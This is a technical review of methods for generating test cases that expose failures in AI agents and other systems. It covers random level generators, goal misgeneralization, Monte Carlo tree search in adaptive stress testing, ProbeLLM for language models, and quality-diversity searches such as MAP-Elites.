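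In another experiment, agents played levels in a fixed order. Each episode began at the first level, and the agent moved on to the next only if it succeeded. Agents rarely got past the twentieth level, but in most games they became competent at the first several and seemed to be making progress. When the experimenters put the levels in random order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

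Random levels work well for testing whether an agent has memorised its training levels or learned the task, because almost any new level separates the two. They are useless for a question if the generator's rules exclude the levels needed to answer it. In the CoinRun levels that *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* used for training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. A tester could draw a million new levels from that generator without learning whether the agent was pursuing the coin or just running to the right.

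Agents were much more likely to go for the coin in the test levels when just 2% of their training levels had the coin in a random place. A tester whose generator moved the coin that often would need 149 random levels for a 95% chance of including at least one with a moved coin. Small changes of position during training may not be enough, though. In the maze game, agents continued to use the corner as a guide until the cheese could appear in quite a large region around it.

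### Simple mazes that defeat strong agents

Random testing can also miss failures that the generator is able to produce. *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis* (Ruderman, Everett et al., 2018) studied agents that navigate 3D mazes from a first-person view and, on average, did as well as people. The researchers searched for maze structures in which the agents did badly, and found surprisingly simple mazes in which the agents failed to find the goal.

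*Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) describes the same work. Random sampling almost never found a maze where the agent had a high probability of failure, but the search found mazes where that probability was close to 1. One of the paper's search methods needs only the agent's rewards and no access to its inner workings, so a tester could use it on almost any agent.

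The failure probability stayed high even after the researchers removed many of the walls, which is evidence against the explanation that the mazes were simply too complicated. Other explanations remain possible, for example that the agents could not recognise the goal or that they explored in a way that suited only their training mazes.

Ruderman and colleagues also found that the failures transferred to other agents, even those with significantly different architectures. The cause may therefore be something the agents share, such as the distribution of training mazes, rather than a quirk of one neural network. A maze that every agent fails is good evidence of a shared weakness, but it doesn't help a tester tell those agents apart.

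*Optimising Worlds to Evaluate and Influence Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019) warns that many randomly generated worlds are similar or simplistic, which can make testers overconfident. Its method trains a neural network to compress the output of a hand-written generator into a short list of numbers, then searches over those numbers. In a racing game, the search found tracks with sharp corners on which an agent with a high average reward did badly, and short tracks without sharp corners on which it did very well. Comparing the two groups of tracks suggests why the agent fails, which its average reward alone would not.

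### Fresh tasks for language models

Language models learn from enormous amounts of text, which may include the questions and answers from published tests. A generator can produce new questions for every test, so a model can't simply recall the answers.

*REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley et al., 2025) provides more than 100 generators for problems in areas such as algebra, logic and graph theory, each with a program that checks the answers. Most of these problems are closer to exam questions than to worlds an agent acts in, but the generators work in the same way. On the hard settings, scores for models from early 2025 ranged from 20.3% for Gemma 3 27B to 63.5% for o3-mini. Models trained specifically to reason did best. DeepSeek-R1 scored 59.5%, compared with 41.5% for Llama 4 Maverick, a general-purpose model.

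The smallest tasks must eventually repeat problems, although Stojanovski and colleagues say that no two generated problems are identical. In one of their exercises, a model must spell words backwards, starting with three-letter words, which a generator will soon exhaust. In larger tasks, repeats should be rare enough not to matter.

A more serious limitation is that a model can practise on the generator itself. In Berseth's tests, a small language model, Qwen3.5-4B, scored 0.228 when prompted to reason before each move. After training on 250,000 examples from the hand-written solvers, it scored 0.447, ahead of GPT-5 mini at 0.309. The test levels used different seeds from the training levels, so memorised layouts can't explain the improvement. GPT-5 mini did best on the tasks that required adapting to unfamiliar rules or noise, with 0.437, so the overall scores alone are misleading about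 how the two models compare on unfamiliar problems.

Practice on a generator can also build broader skills. Stojanovski and colleagues trained another small model only on algorithmic problems, and its accuracy on algebra rose from 23.8% to 52.9%. Training on the mathematical generators raised one model's score by 9.7 points on MATH, an established test, but by only 0.5 points on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. To find out how far such skills extend, a tester needs problems from a generator the model hasn't practised on.

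Benchmark designers also choose between fixed and newly generated levels. Berseth tests every agent on the same 25 levels for each task and difficulty, which makes comparisons fairer because no agent gets easier levels. But the seeds are public, so a developer could train on those exact levels. *ArgGYM* provides both a fixed set of puzzles and a way to generate new ones.

Small samples can also make differences between agents look more certain than they are. If an agent succeeds in about half of 25 random levels, the 95% margin of error is roughly 20 percentage points. Over all 3,700 of Berseth's test episodes, it would be less than two points.

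### Settings that do and don't control difficulty

Testers want some control over difficulty because a level gives little information if every agent passes it or every agent fails it. In *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026), three models solved only 6 of 150 generated mazes. When the chance of success is 4%, a pass-or-fail result provides at most about 0.24 bits of information on average, compared with a maximum of 1 bit when the chance is 50%.

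Some generators control difficulty well. *Anchor* measured the share of tasks that agents solved at least once in five attempts. For coding agents, this share fell from 70.5% on tasks the generator labelled easy to 22.3% on those it labelled hard. For browser agents, it fell from 46.5% to 7.7%. *REASONING GYM* also reports steep drops, but they vary by subject. Moving from easy to hard settings cut DeepSeek-R1's accuracy by 61.8% on code but only 11.8% on geometry.

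Some generator settings have little effect on difficulty. *Video Models Reason Early* (2026) tested models that solve a maze by generating a video of the solution, and found almost no correlation between the density of obstacles and difficulty, so adding obstacles would have been a poor way to make the mazes harder. Even mazes with more than 75% of their squares under water, which left a single narrow corridor, caused few failures. Mazes were much harder when the goal looked close but the route to it was long. In these, the models often generated a video in which the goal slid towards the agent.

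A difficulty setting that works on average may still be a poor predictor of how hard a particular level is. Procgen's easy and hard settings describe distributions of levels, and difficulty varies widely within each. *ArgGYM* describes its 15 configurations as increasingly rich in structure, but not as a calibrated scale of difficulty.

One remedy is to measure difficulty by running a baseline. *Failing to Explore* (2026) adjusts a different feature in each of its search tasks, such as the width of the peak the agent has to find, and calibrates the levels by how well a baseline does. Difficulty measured this way is still relative to that baseline, and a level that is hard for one agent may be easy for another.

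Generated tasks can look more varied than they are. A generator that changes the names and numbers in a story can produce a million tasks that all require the same few actions. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) therefore starts from the actions. It samples sequences of tool calls, groups similar sequences, picks a representative from each group and then writes a task around it.

Superficial changes are useful for controlled comparisons. If an agent solves a problem and then fails when only the variable names change, the structure of the problem can't be the cause. *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* applies the same principle to the mechanisms in its mazes. It varies them one at a time while keeping the graphics, available actions and scoring the same, and gives partial credit based on an exact solution. Although almost every run failed,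 the comparisons and partial credit made it possible to trace failures to long routes and to difficulty in discovering what objects such as switches do. As a next step, the paper proposes describing the mazes in words. If a model solves a maze described in words but fails when shown the same maze as a picture, the failure comes from perception rather than planning.

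## Monte Carlo tree search for test cases

Monte Carlo tree search builds each test case one decision at a time, returning most often to beginnings that have scored well. A random generator doesn't use earlier results, so even if the mouse has failed in every maze with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, the generator is no more likely to put the cheese there next time.

When the program builds a maze, the first decision might be where to put the cheese, the second where the mouse starts, and the rest where the walls go. The possible sequences of decisions form a tree, with an empty maze at the root and a complete maze at the end of every path. The tree is usually too large to store, so the program adds only the parts it visits. For each branch, it records the number of visits and the average reward of the runs that passed through it. The tester decides what earns a reward, which in most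 testing research is a failure by the system under test.

### The four steps

*LLM-Based Test Case Generation in DBMS through Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026), which applies the method to database software, gives the usual four steps. For a maze, they work like this:

1. Selection: starting at the root, the program follows the highest-scoring branch at each point until it reaches the edge of the stored tree.
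2. Expansion: it adds a new branch there, such as a new position for a wall.
3. Simulation: it makes the remaining decisions, usually at random, and runs the mouse in the finished maze. Researchers call this a rollout.
4. Backup: it updates the visit count and average reward of every branch on the path.

The score in the first step is usually an upper confidence bound:

score = Q + c √(ln N / n).

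Here Q is the branch's average reward, n is the number of visits to the branch, and N is the number of visits to the point where the branch starts. The second term is a bonus for branches with few visits, scaled by the constant c.

Suppose a failure earns a reward of 1, c is 1, and the program has made 100 visits to a point with two branches. One branch puts the cheese in the bottom-right corner and the other puts it in the middle.

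| Branch | Visits | Failures | Average reward | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the bottom-right corner | 96 | 48 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.72 |
| Cheese in the middle | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.07 | 1.32 |

The program chooses the middle because four runs are weak evidence, even though the mouse has failed there less often. If the mouse then succeeds there eight times in a row, the middle's score falls to 0.71 and the program goes back to the corner. With c = 0.2, the corner would have scored 0.54 and the middle 0.46, so the program would have stayed with the corner.

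### The most likely path to a failure

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) used tree search on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The search controls the disturbances, which are anything random in the system's surroundings. In these experiments, the disturbances were the manoeuvres pilots made when they were not following an instruction from the system.

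Almost any system will fail if the disturbances are bad enough. An oncoming car can always swerve into your lane at the last moment, for example, and no driver could avoid the crash. Lee and colleagues therefore look for the most likely failure. If x_t is the disturbance at step t and s_t is the state of the simulation, the search tries to

maximise p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × … × p(x_T | s_T), subject to the run ending in a failure.

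The probabilities come from a model of normal conditions, which in this case other researchers had fitted to radar data from US airspace. Tree search adds rewards, so each step earns log p(x_t | s_t), and these sum to the log of the product of the probabilities. A run also earns a constant R if it ends in a failure, or loses d, the closest distance between the aircraft, if it doesn't. Because this penalty is smaller for a near miss than for an uneventful flight, it can guide the search before any failures have been found. If R is large enough compared with −d, the search prioritizes reaching a failure and then finding more likely ones.

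ACAS X came as a compiled program whose internal state was inaccessible, so the search couldn't save a position and continue from it later. Lee and colleagues solved this by letting the search choose only the seed for the simulator's random numbers at each step. The same seeds always produce the same encounter, so the search can return to any point in the tree by resetting the simulator and replaying the seeds that led there. The simulator needs only three functions: reset, advance by a step, and check whether the run is over. Seeds chosen at random produce disturbances with their normal frequencies, so each rollout is an ordinary random simulation.

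This creates another problem, because there are billions of seeds. If the program tried a new one on every visit, it would never return to an old one, and each average would rest on a single run. The solution is progressive widening, which allows a point with N visits to have only about

k N^α

branches. Lee and colleagues set k to 0.5 and α to 0.85, which allows about 25 seeds after 100 visits and about 320 after 2,000. When a point has reached its limit, the program has to choose among the existing seeds by their scores.

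The search looked for near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. It found them in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. In some of the three-aircraft cases, each aircraft received conflicting coordination messages from the other two, and all three were told to fly at the same climb rate. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it. Lee and colleagues also tried direct Monte Carlo simulation, which draws the disturbances at random, and it found no near mid-air collisions in the same amount of computing time.

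The search found no near-collisions in the other 82 two-aircraft encounters, either because it missed them or because there were none to find. The likelihoods also depend on the simulator, which left out the early warnings that pilots receive about nearby traffic. Lee and colleagues therefore expect sudden aggressive manoeuvres to be even rarer in real flight than the simulator predicts.

Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) point out in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* that the likelihood of the most likely failure is an upper limit on the likelihood of any other. The search provides this limit only if it finds the most likely failure, and they warn that it can settle on a local optimum instead. Even then, the limit applies only to each individual path. Many unlikely paths can add up to a substantial chance of failure, so a tester who wants to bound the overall failure rate still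 needs random sampling.

### Comparisons with other searches

In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020) tested software that turns a flight plan into a path for the autopilot. They counted a failure when the software's length for a turn disagreed with the length implied by the turn's angle and radius. The software takes a complete plan as input, so they treated each of the plan's 12 waypoints as one decision and ran the software only when the plan was finished.

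The alternatives tested included the cross-entropy method, which draws a batch of test cases, shifts its sampling distribution towards the best ones, and repeats. Each method had 5,000 runs.

| Method | Failures found | Run with the first failure |
|---|---|---|
| Random routes from a navigation database | 0 | None |
| Direct Monte Carlo simulation | 5 | 128 |
| Cross-entropy method | 24 | 249 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 4,394 | 61 |

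The tree search's failures were also about ten times as likely, under the model, as those from direct simulation. After about 500 runs, the search began to exploit the failures it had found, and Moss and colleagues note that some of the resulting cases differ only slightly. Many of the 4,394 failures were caused by two identical waypoints in a row. Only the tree search found failures in which the waypoints were close together but not identical. In one of these, the waypoints were about 486 feet apart and the turn ran about three nautical miles too far.

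The methods differed in more than the use of a tree. Moss and colleagues also inserted the best decision so far into the middle of each tree-search rollout, which they say sped up the discovery of failures. Direct simulation did not include this step.

Monte Carlo tree search did worse than deep reinforcement learning in a driving simulation. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) compared the two methods in three scenarios at a pedestrian crossing. Deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network to choose the disturbances, found more probable collisions in all three, and the paper reports that it used less than 1% as many simulator steps as tree search.

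| Scenario | Steps reported for tree search | Steps for deep reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, 2 metres from the road | 491 million | 0.8 million |
| One pedestrian, 4 metres from the road | 1.85 million | 0.8 million |
| Two pedestrians | 1.61 billion | 1 million |

The 1% figure is wrong for the second scenario, where the share is 43%. Koren and colleagues also multiplied the average tree-search step counts by 100 to represent the number of steps needed for confidence in the result. In the second scenario, a single search took about 18,500 steps on average to find a collision, far fewer than the network needed. In the other two scenarios, the average single search would still have needed about 6 and 16 times as many steps as the network.

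The network also had more information. Its input included the pedestrians' positions relative to the car and how fast they were moving, while the tree search had only the seeds it had chosen. When there were two pedestrians, one seed controlled both, so the search couldn't keep a good move by one while changing the other's. The experiment is therefore better evidence against searching over seeds without information about the simulation's state than against tree search in general.

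The usefulness of the test cases also depends on how failure is defined. In the first and third scenarios, Koren and colleagues blamed the pedestrian for the collision, and they say these cases gave the car's designer no insight. The second was more useful because the car ignored pedestrians until they stepped into the road. Koren and colleagues suggest counting only collisions for which the car is responsible.

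### Failures that only one system has

Lee and colleagues also developed a version called differential stress testing, which looks for cases where one system fails and another doesn't. It runs two copies of the simulator side by side, with the system under test in one and a baseline in the other, and gives both the same seeds. The final reward is

(R if the first system fails, −d₁ if it doesn't) − (R if the second system fails, −d₂ if it doesn't),

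where d₁ and d₂ are the two miss distances. The log-likelihoods of both runs are added at each step. The two simulators count as one larger simulator, so the search algorithm needs no changes.

The study compared ACAS X with TCAS, the system it was designed to replace. Other simulations had found that ACAS X reduced the probability of a near mid-air collision by 17% to 54%, so cases in which only ACAS X failed were bound to be rare. The search ran 3,000 iterations from each of 2,700 starting positions and kept the ten best paths for each position.

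| Search target | Paths with a near-collision, out of 27,000 | Starting positions they came from |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS X fails and TCAS does not | 28 | 10 |
| TCAS fails and ACAS X does not | 39 | 22 |

The number of starting positions is probably the better comparison, since paths from the same start may be nearly identical. Neither column gives a failure rate, because the search was designed to find failures. Lee and colleagues still found it reassuring that the results broadly agreed with the earlier simulations.

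The individual cases helped explain how the systems differ. ACAS X tends to alert later, which reduces unnecessary alarms but sometimes leaves too little time when aircraft are climbing or descending fast. TCAS sometimes gave an instruction and then reversed it. In one encounter, the aircraft crossed in altitude three times before the near-collision because the pilots took several seconds to respond. A search for failures in ACAS X alone would not have shown which of those failures TCAS could avoid.

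The same method could help a tester choose between hypotheses about a single agent. The tester could put a mouse trained to seek cheese in one simulator and a mouse trained to seek the corner in the other, and search for mazes where only one gets the cheese. This would exclude Maze A, where both usually succeed, and Maze C, where both always fail. The tester would then run the target mouse in the remaining mazes.

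The differential reward is still not a measure of information. Leaving out the miss distances and likelihoods, and setting R to 1, its average is p₁ − p₂, the difference between the two failure probabilities. For two equally likely hypotheses, the expected information gain from seeing whether the mouse fails is

h((p₁ + p₂)/2) − (h(p₁) + h(p₂))/2,

where h is the entropy in bits. If the failure probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25, the difference is 0.5 and the gain is 0.19 bits. If they are 0.5 and 0, the difference is again 0.5 but the gain is 0.31 bits, because a single failure would rule out the second hypothesis. The differential reward is also negative when the second model fails more often, although such a maze is just as informative. A tester would have to search in both directions, as Lee and colleagues did, or reward the size of the difference whatever its sign.

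A difference between two systems can also be due to luck. Identical systems given the same seeds always behave identically, which prevents some false alarms. But once two different systems have acted differently, the same seed can produce different disturbances, so a promising case is worth repeating with new seeds to see whether the difference persists.

### ProbeLLM

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *PROBELLM*, applied tree search to language models that answer questions. Here each point in the tree is a complete question, and its branches lead to new questions that another language model generates from it. The search scores a question v, generated from a question u, as

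E(v)/N(v) + β √(ln N(u) / N(v)),

where N(v) is the number of times the search has generated a question from v, E(v) is how many of those the target model got wrong, and β plays the role of c. The reward is therefore the failure rate.

ProbeLLM keeps two trees and uses the same kind of rule to choose between them. In the broad tree, the generator receives representative examples of the questions so far and must find a different topic. In the local tree, it changes details of an existing question, such as a name, to test whether the failure recurs. The generator can run Python code and search the web to check the correct answer.

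Huang and colleagues tested 12 models from 2024 and 2025. They started from questions in five benchmarks and ran 100 simulations per benchmark for each model. Error rates ranged from 31% to 90%. On one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, they also compared ProbeLLM with two other methods, AutoDetect and PAIR. AutoDetect identifies topics behind past failures and writes harder questions on them, while PAIR repeatedly rewrites a prompt to make an attack succeed.

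| Starting benchmark | ProbeLLM | AutoDetect | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 75% | 45% | 35% |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 90% | 46% | 38% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 86% | 67% | 46% |
| SuperGLUE (language understanding) | 71% | 38% | 44% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 78% | 56% | 40% |

A higher error rate partly reflects harder questions, but it also depends on which model writes them. DeepSeek-V3.2 had an average error rate of 41% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the questions and 56% when Llama 3.3 70B did. More failures are not always more informative, since the result of one question provides at most 0.47 bits when a model fails 90% of the time.

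Some apparent failures may also come from mistakes in the questions. Human reviewers judged 93.6% of the reference answers correct. If the other 6.4% were all wrong and ProbeLLM counted each as a failure, they would make up about a fifth of the failures of a model with a 30% error rate.

Grouping failures is more useful for understanding a model than measuring its error rate. ProbeLLM describes each error in words, groups failures whose questions and errors are similar, and treats each group as a possible failure mode. It found 19 groups for Llama 3.1 8B and 11 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 4 and 2 among their failures on the original benchmarks. About 37% of the Llama model's failures fitted no group, a smaller share than with AutoDetect (61%) or PAIR (77%). When reviewers saw four failures from one group and one from another, they picked out the odd one 93% of the time.

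To describe a group of failures, ProbeLLM also looks for the most similar questions that the model answered correctly. Comparing the two can suggest possible causes of the failures. If a model handles one calculation but fails when a single step changes, the tester can write new questions that vary only that step.

The average cost per test case was between $0.048 and $0.097, depending on the benchmark and the tree, so 500 test cases would cost less than $50. The test cases are single questions with definite answers, but testing an agent that acts over many steps also requires a working environment and a way to score its actions.

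### When a tree helps

A tree is useful when early decisions help predict the result. If two aircraft turn towards each other early in an encounter, many continuations will bring them close together, so that beginning is worth more runs. If a failure depends on an exact combination of every decision, the average reward after the first few will be of little use in predicting it, and the search will do no better than random sampling until it finds a failure by chance.

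The program must also be able to return to a promising beginning. It can do this by replaying the same seeds if the simulator takes all its randomness from them. Replaying may fail if the agent browses live websites or depends on a remote language model, because the same decisions can lead to a different situation. Averages can still be useful then, but the search needs more visits to estimate them. ProbeLLM avoids the problem because every question starts from scratch.

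Even in a suitable simulator, tree search needs many runs before it improves much on random sampling. *Adaptive Sequential Test Planning for Multi-Mechanism Reliability Qualification* (Elhagrasy, Hill and Ivanov, 2026) used tree search to plan stress tests for a simulated computer chip. A test succeeded if one kind of wear reached a measurable level before either of two others destroyed the chip. Tree search succeeded in 19.4% of its first 500 attempts and 54% of its last 500, out of 5,000 in total. Random choices succeeded in 16% of attempts and a fixed plan in 22%. If each run of a language-model agent took ten minutes, the first 500 runs would take about three and a half days.

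ProbeLLM used only 100 simulations per benchmark, divided between two trees, and its experiments don't show how much the trees contributed. Searching deeper raised the error rate on four of the five benchmarks, but the ratio of broad to local search had no consistent relationship with the error rate. Huang and colleagues also changed the tools and the question-writing model, but never tested the method without the trees. A more direct test would keep the generator, tools and budget the same and pick the starting question for each new question at random.

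Elhagrasy and colleagues raised the exploration constant from about 1.4 to 2 and found only a small effect. This is unsurprising, because their successful tests had returns of around 20,000, while the exploration bonus could never exceed about 6. Unless their program rescales the returns, the search almost always chose the branch with the best average, and nearly all of the exploration came from progressive widening.

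### Rewarding information instead of failure

A tester who wants to tell hypotheses apart can keep the four steps and change only the reward. Each time the search completes a maze, it would run a model of each hypothesis, instead of the target mouse, in that maze several times. It would estimate each model's failure probability from these runs, calculate the expected information gain and use that as the reward. The target mouse would then run only in the best maze, so the search would use none of the budget for testing the target.

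Suppose the search has put the cheese away from the top-left corner and is choosing where to put a wall. A search that rewards failure will seal off the cheese, producing Maze C, while one that rewards information will leave a path to it, producing Maze B.

Too few runs can make a useless maze look informative. In Maze D, a coin flip decides whether the mouse gets the cheese, so the true gain is 0. If the search runs each model once, with independent coin flips, their results will differ half the time. When they differ, the estimated gain is 1 bit, so the estimate averages 0.5 bits. With ten runs of each model, the average falls to about 0.04 bits. A search that compares thousands of mazes will still tend to pick one whose estimate is too high by chance, so the tester should estimate its gain again with new runs before using it.

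The search can also plan several tests in a row. The tree's branches then represent both the tester's choices and the possible outcomes, and the reward for each test is the uncertainty before it minus the uncertainty after it. These rewards add up to the total reduction in uncertainty. Two runs in Maze B would reduce uncertainty by an average of about 0.53 bits and then 0.21, or 0.74 in total. Each iteration has to start by sampling a hypothesis about the mouse's goal from the tester's current beliefs. If every iteration assumed the same goal, the search would favour tests that happen to suit a mouse with that goal.

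The chip-testing work by Elhagrasy and colleagues comes close to this. Their program estimates the chip's hidden properties and updates the estimate after each measurement. The reward for a successful test is 20,000, minus 5,000 times any remaining uncertainty above a target of 0.01. They measure uncertainty as the sum of the estimates' variances rather than in bits.

In the best test, the uncertainty fell from about 0.31 to 0.044. The penalty for the remaining uncertainty was only 170, less than 1% of the reward for success, so the reward favored completing the test much more than learning about the chip. The reported experiments removed several other parts of the reward but not the penalties for uncertainty, so it isn't clear whether these penalties affected which tests the search chose.

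Elhagrasy and colleagues' search also replays the same simulated chip, with the same hidden properties, in all 5,000 iterations, even after an iteration destroys it, which would be impossible with a real chip. A search for information should average over many possible chips. They describe a version that does this but leave it for future work because it would need more computation.

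## Quality-diversity search for varied failures

A search for failures can keep finding the same kind. For example, repeated waypoints caused many of the failures in Moss and colleagues' flight software. Quality-diversity search avoids this by making each new level compete for a place in the archive only with levels of the same type. Within each type, it can favor the levels in which the agent does worst.

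### MAP-Elites step by step

The best-known algorithm of this kind is MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015. The tester chooses a few descriptors, which are measurable features of a level or of the agent's behaviour in it, and divides their ranges into cells. The program puts some random levels into their cells, then repeats four steps:

1. Pick a stored level at random.
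2. Mutate it by making a small change, such as moving a few walls.
3. Run the agent in the new level and measure the level's quality and descriptors.
4. Store the new level in the matching cell if the cell is empty or the new level beats the occupant. Otherwise, discard it.

Suppose a tester wants to know which mazes are hard for the mouse. Quality is regret, the best achievable return minus the mouse's. The descriptors are the share of squares that are walls (under 20%, 20–40% or over 40%) and the shortest path to the cheese (under 10 steps, 10–20 or over 20), which gives nine cells. The first six levels might go like this:

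| Level | Origin | Walls | Path | Regret | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Random | 30% | 14 | 0.2 | Fills a cell |
| 2 | Random | 35% | 16 | 0.4 | Replaces level 1 |
| 3 | Random | 15% | 8 | 0.1 | Fills a cell |
| 4 | Mutation of level 3 | 15% | 9 | 0.05 | Loses to level 3 |
| 5 | Mutation of level 2 | 38% | 24 | 0.3 | Fills a cell |
| 6 | Mutation of level 5 | 42% | 28 | 0.7 | Fills a cell |

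The archive now looks like this, with the regret of each stored level:

| | Short path | Medium path | Long path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few walls | 0.1 | Empty | Empty |
| Some walls | Empty | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Many walls | Empty | Empty | 0.7 |

Level 5 has lower regret than its parent, level 2. A search that kept only the highest-regret level found so far would have discarded level 5 and would not have reached level 6 by this route. Researchers call such levels stepping stones.

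Two numbers summarise an archive. Archive coverage is the share of cells that hold a level, here 4 out of 9, or 44%. The QD-score is the total quality of the stored levels, with empty cells counting as zero:

QD-score = 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.7 = 1.5.

Five levels with a regret of 0.3 each would also give 1.5, so it helps to report both numbers.

Some cells may be impossible to fill. On a 15-by-15 grid without walls, no two squares are more than 28 steps apart, so a cell for wall-free mazes with longer paths would stay empty. Other cells can be filled only with unsolvable levels. For example, Norstein, Ellefsen and Glette (2023), in *Open-ended search for environments and adapted agents using MAP-Elites*, mapped terrains for simulated walking creatures by maximum height and average steepness. The terrains that were high but not steep on average all had a tall wall just after the start, which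 no creature could pass.

### Sharing control of a robot arm

*A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Fontaine and Nikolaidis, 2020) tested a program that helps a person steer a robot arm. The user pushes a joystick towards one of several bottles. The program estimates which bottle the user wants and moves the arm towards it.

Each scenario sets the positions of the bottles and five sideways errors in a simulated user's path. Quality is the time the arm takes to reach the right bottle, up to a limit of 10 seconds, so scenarios in which the program does badly score higher. In one experiment, the descriptors were the distance between two bottles (25 intervals) and the overall size of the user's errors (100 intervals), which made 2,500 cells.

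The experiment compared MAP-Elites with random sampling and with CMA-ES, an optimiser that looks for a single worst scenario. Each method had 10,000 runs in each of five trials. The last column below shows the QD-score divided by the number of filled cells.

| Method | Archive coverage | QD-score | Average time per filled cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 48.4% | 7,782 | 6.4 seconds |
| CMA-ES | 38.9% | 7,422 | 7.6 seconds |
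| MAP-Elites | 63.0% | 11,216 | 7.1 seconds |

CMA-ES found scenarios that took longer on average, but they filled far fewer cells. MAP-Elites also had the highest coverage and QD-score in two other experiments, one with a different descriptor and one with a third bottle.

Random sampling left gaps because scenarios spread evenly over the parameters are not spread evenly over the descriptors. The size of the user's errors is the square root of the sum of their squares, so it is close to zero only if all five errors are. The chance that all five are within a tenth of their maximum is 1 in 100,000, so a sample of 10,000 scenarios would probably include none. MAP-Elites can reach these scenarios gradually by mutating ones that already have small errors.

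The most surprising failure involved users who made almost no errors. If one bottle stood directly behind the other and the user steered towards the back one, the arm stopped at the front one. Fontaine and Nikolaidis replayed the scenario and read the program's code to find out why. The program's cost function drops near any bottle, so as the arm passed the front bottle, the program assigned too high a probability to that bottle being the user's goal. When they removed that part of the cost function, the arm reached the right bottle. A real user could free the arm by pushing the joystick as far as it would go, but would have to work against the robot.

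### Football situations that defeat TiZero

*Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri et al., 2024) used a method called MADRID to look for weaknesses in TiZero, an AI system that had trained for 45 days to play 11-a-side football in a simulator. TiZero was the strongest system for this version of the game. Each level sets the starting positions of the ball and 20 players and lasts 128 steps, compared with 3,000 for a full match.

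Calculating regret exactly would require a perfect football team. MADRID instead uses 51 reference teams: 48 versions of TiZero saved during its training and three simple bots that come with the simulator. It estimates regret as

V(reference team, TiZero) − V(TiZero, TiZero),

where V is 1 if the first team scores, −1 if the second team scores and 0 if neither does. If a reference team scores from a position where TiZero, playing against itself, produces no goal, the estimate is 1. The simulator involves chance, so MADRID averages four repeats. Because a better team might do better still, the true average difference is only a lower bound on regret.

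The descriptors are the ball's two coordinates, and a grid divides the pitch into 160 cells. Each reference team has its own grid, which makes 8,160 cells in total. The search uses a variant of MAP-Elites that adapts its mutations based on which ones have worked. It mutates a level by moving the players and the ball by small random amounts.

Samvelyan and colleagues compared MADRID with two simpler searches. The random search kept no archive, and its average regret was slightly below zero because TiZero was stronger than the reference teams in random positions. The targeted search kept the best level in each cell of an archive, as MADRID does, but created every new level from scratch. It did about as well as MADRID at first, then fell behind, which is evidence that mutating good levels helps.

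In about 90% of the levels that MADRID found, a nominally weaker team did better than TiZero. The researchers watched the levels with the highest regret and described 11 weaknesses. TiZero passed to players who were clearly offside, scored own goals, shot from narrow angles and hesitated in front of goal. Sometimes the whole team ran the wrong way and left one attacker without support.

These 11 descriptions may cover fewer than 11 separate failure modes. TiZero's players always sprint, which made it harder for them to stop slow opponents and made their shots less accurate, so one habit could explain two of the weaknesses. A tester could check this by making the players slow down in both kinds of level. The same mistake can also fill many cells, because the descriptors record where the ball starts, not what goes wrong.

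The search was also slow. A run of 5,000 iterations took about eight and a half days on one graphics processor.

### Predicting the agent's behaviour to save runs

If running the agent is expensive, a tester can train a neural network to predict how it will behave. This network is called a surrogate. *Deep Surrogate Assisted MAP-Elites for Automated Hearthstone Deckbuilding* (2021) used the idea to design decks for a card game, and Bhatt, Fontaine and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Surrogate Assisted Generation of Environments*, extended it to levels for AI agents. Their algorithm, DSAGE, works as follows:

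1. Run the agent in some random levels and train the surrogate on the results.
2. Run a quality-diversity search using the surrogate's predictions in place of the agent, which produces a predicted archive.
3. Choose levels from all over the predicted archive, run the real agent in them and store the results in the real archive.
4. Retrain the surrogate on the new results and go back to step 2.

One experiment used 16-by-16 mazes and an agent trained to navigate them. The descriptors were the number of walls and the average number of steps the agent took, with 648 meaning that it never reached the goal. Quality was 1 for a solvable maze and 0 for an unsolvable one. The aim was therefore to find solvable mazes that covered the whole range of behaviour, from quick successes to complete failures.

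Plain MAP-Elites reached a QD-score of 10,481 after 100,000 runs. DSAGE reached the same score after about 33,930 runs and finished at 16,447, which is 57% higher. DSAGE filled about 40% of the 41,472 cells, and MAP-Elites filled about 25%. In a second experiment, on levels for a Super Mario game, DSAGE reached a fixed score after 2,464 runs, while CMA-ME, a quality-diversity algorithm without a surrogate, needed 5,760.

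The surrogate's predictions were often wrong. When Bhatt and colleagues checked a complete predicted archive for the mazes, only 0.06% of the levels belonged in exactly the predicted cell. Its predicted step counts were off by about 97 steps on average. These errors waste runs, but they don't put false results into the real archive, because the surrogate only suggests levels to try, and a level enters the archive only after the agent has run there.

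A surrogate is most useful when runs are slow. The maze agent needed an average of 3.5 seconds per level, so 1.5 million real runs, one after another, would have taken about two months. The surrogate made that many predictions in about 90 seconds. But repeated searching and retraining also take time, and maze experiments with the full method lasted about 30 hours, compared with four to five hours for the versions that didn't select a small, spread-out sample in step 3.

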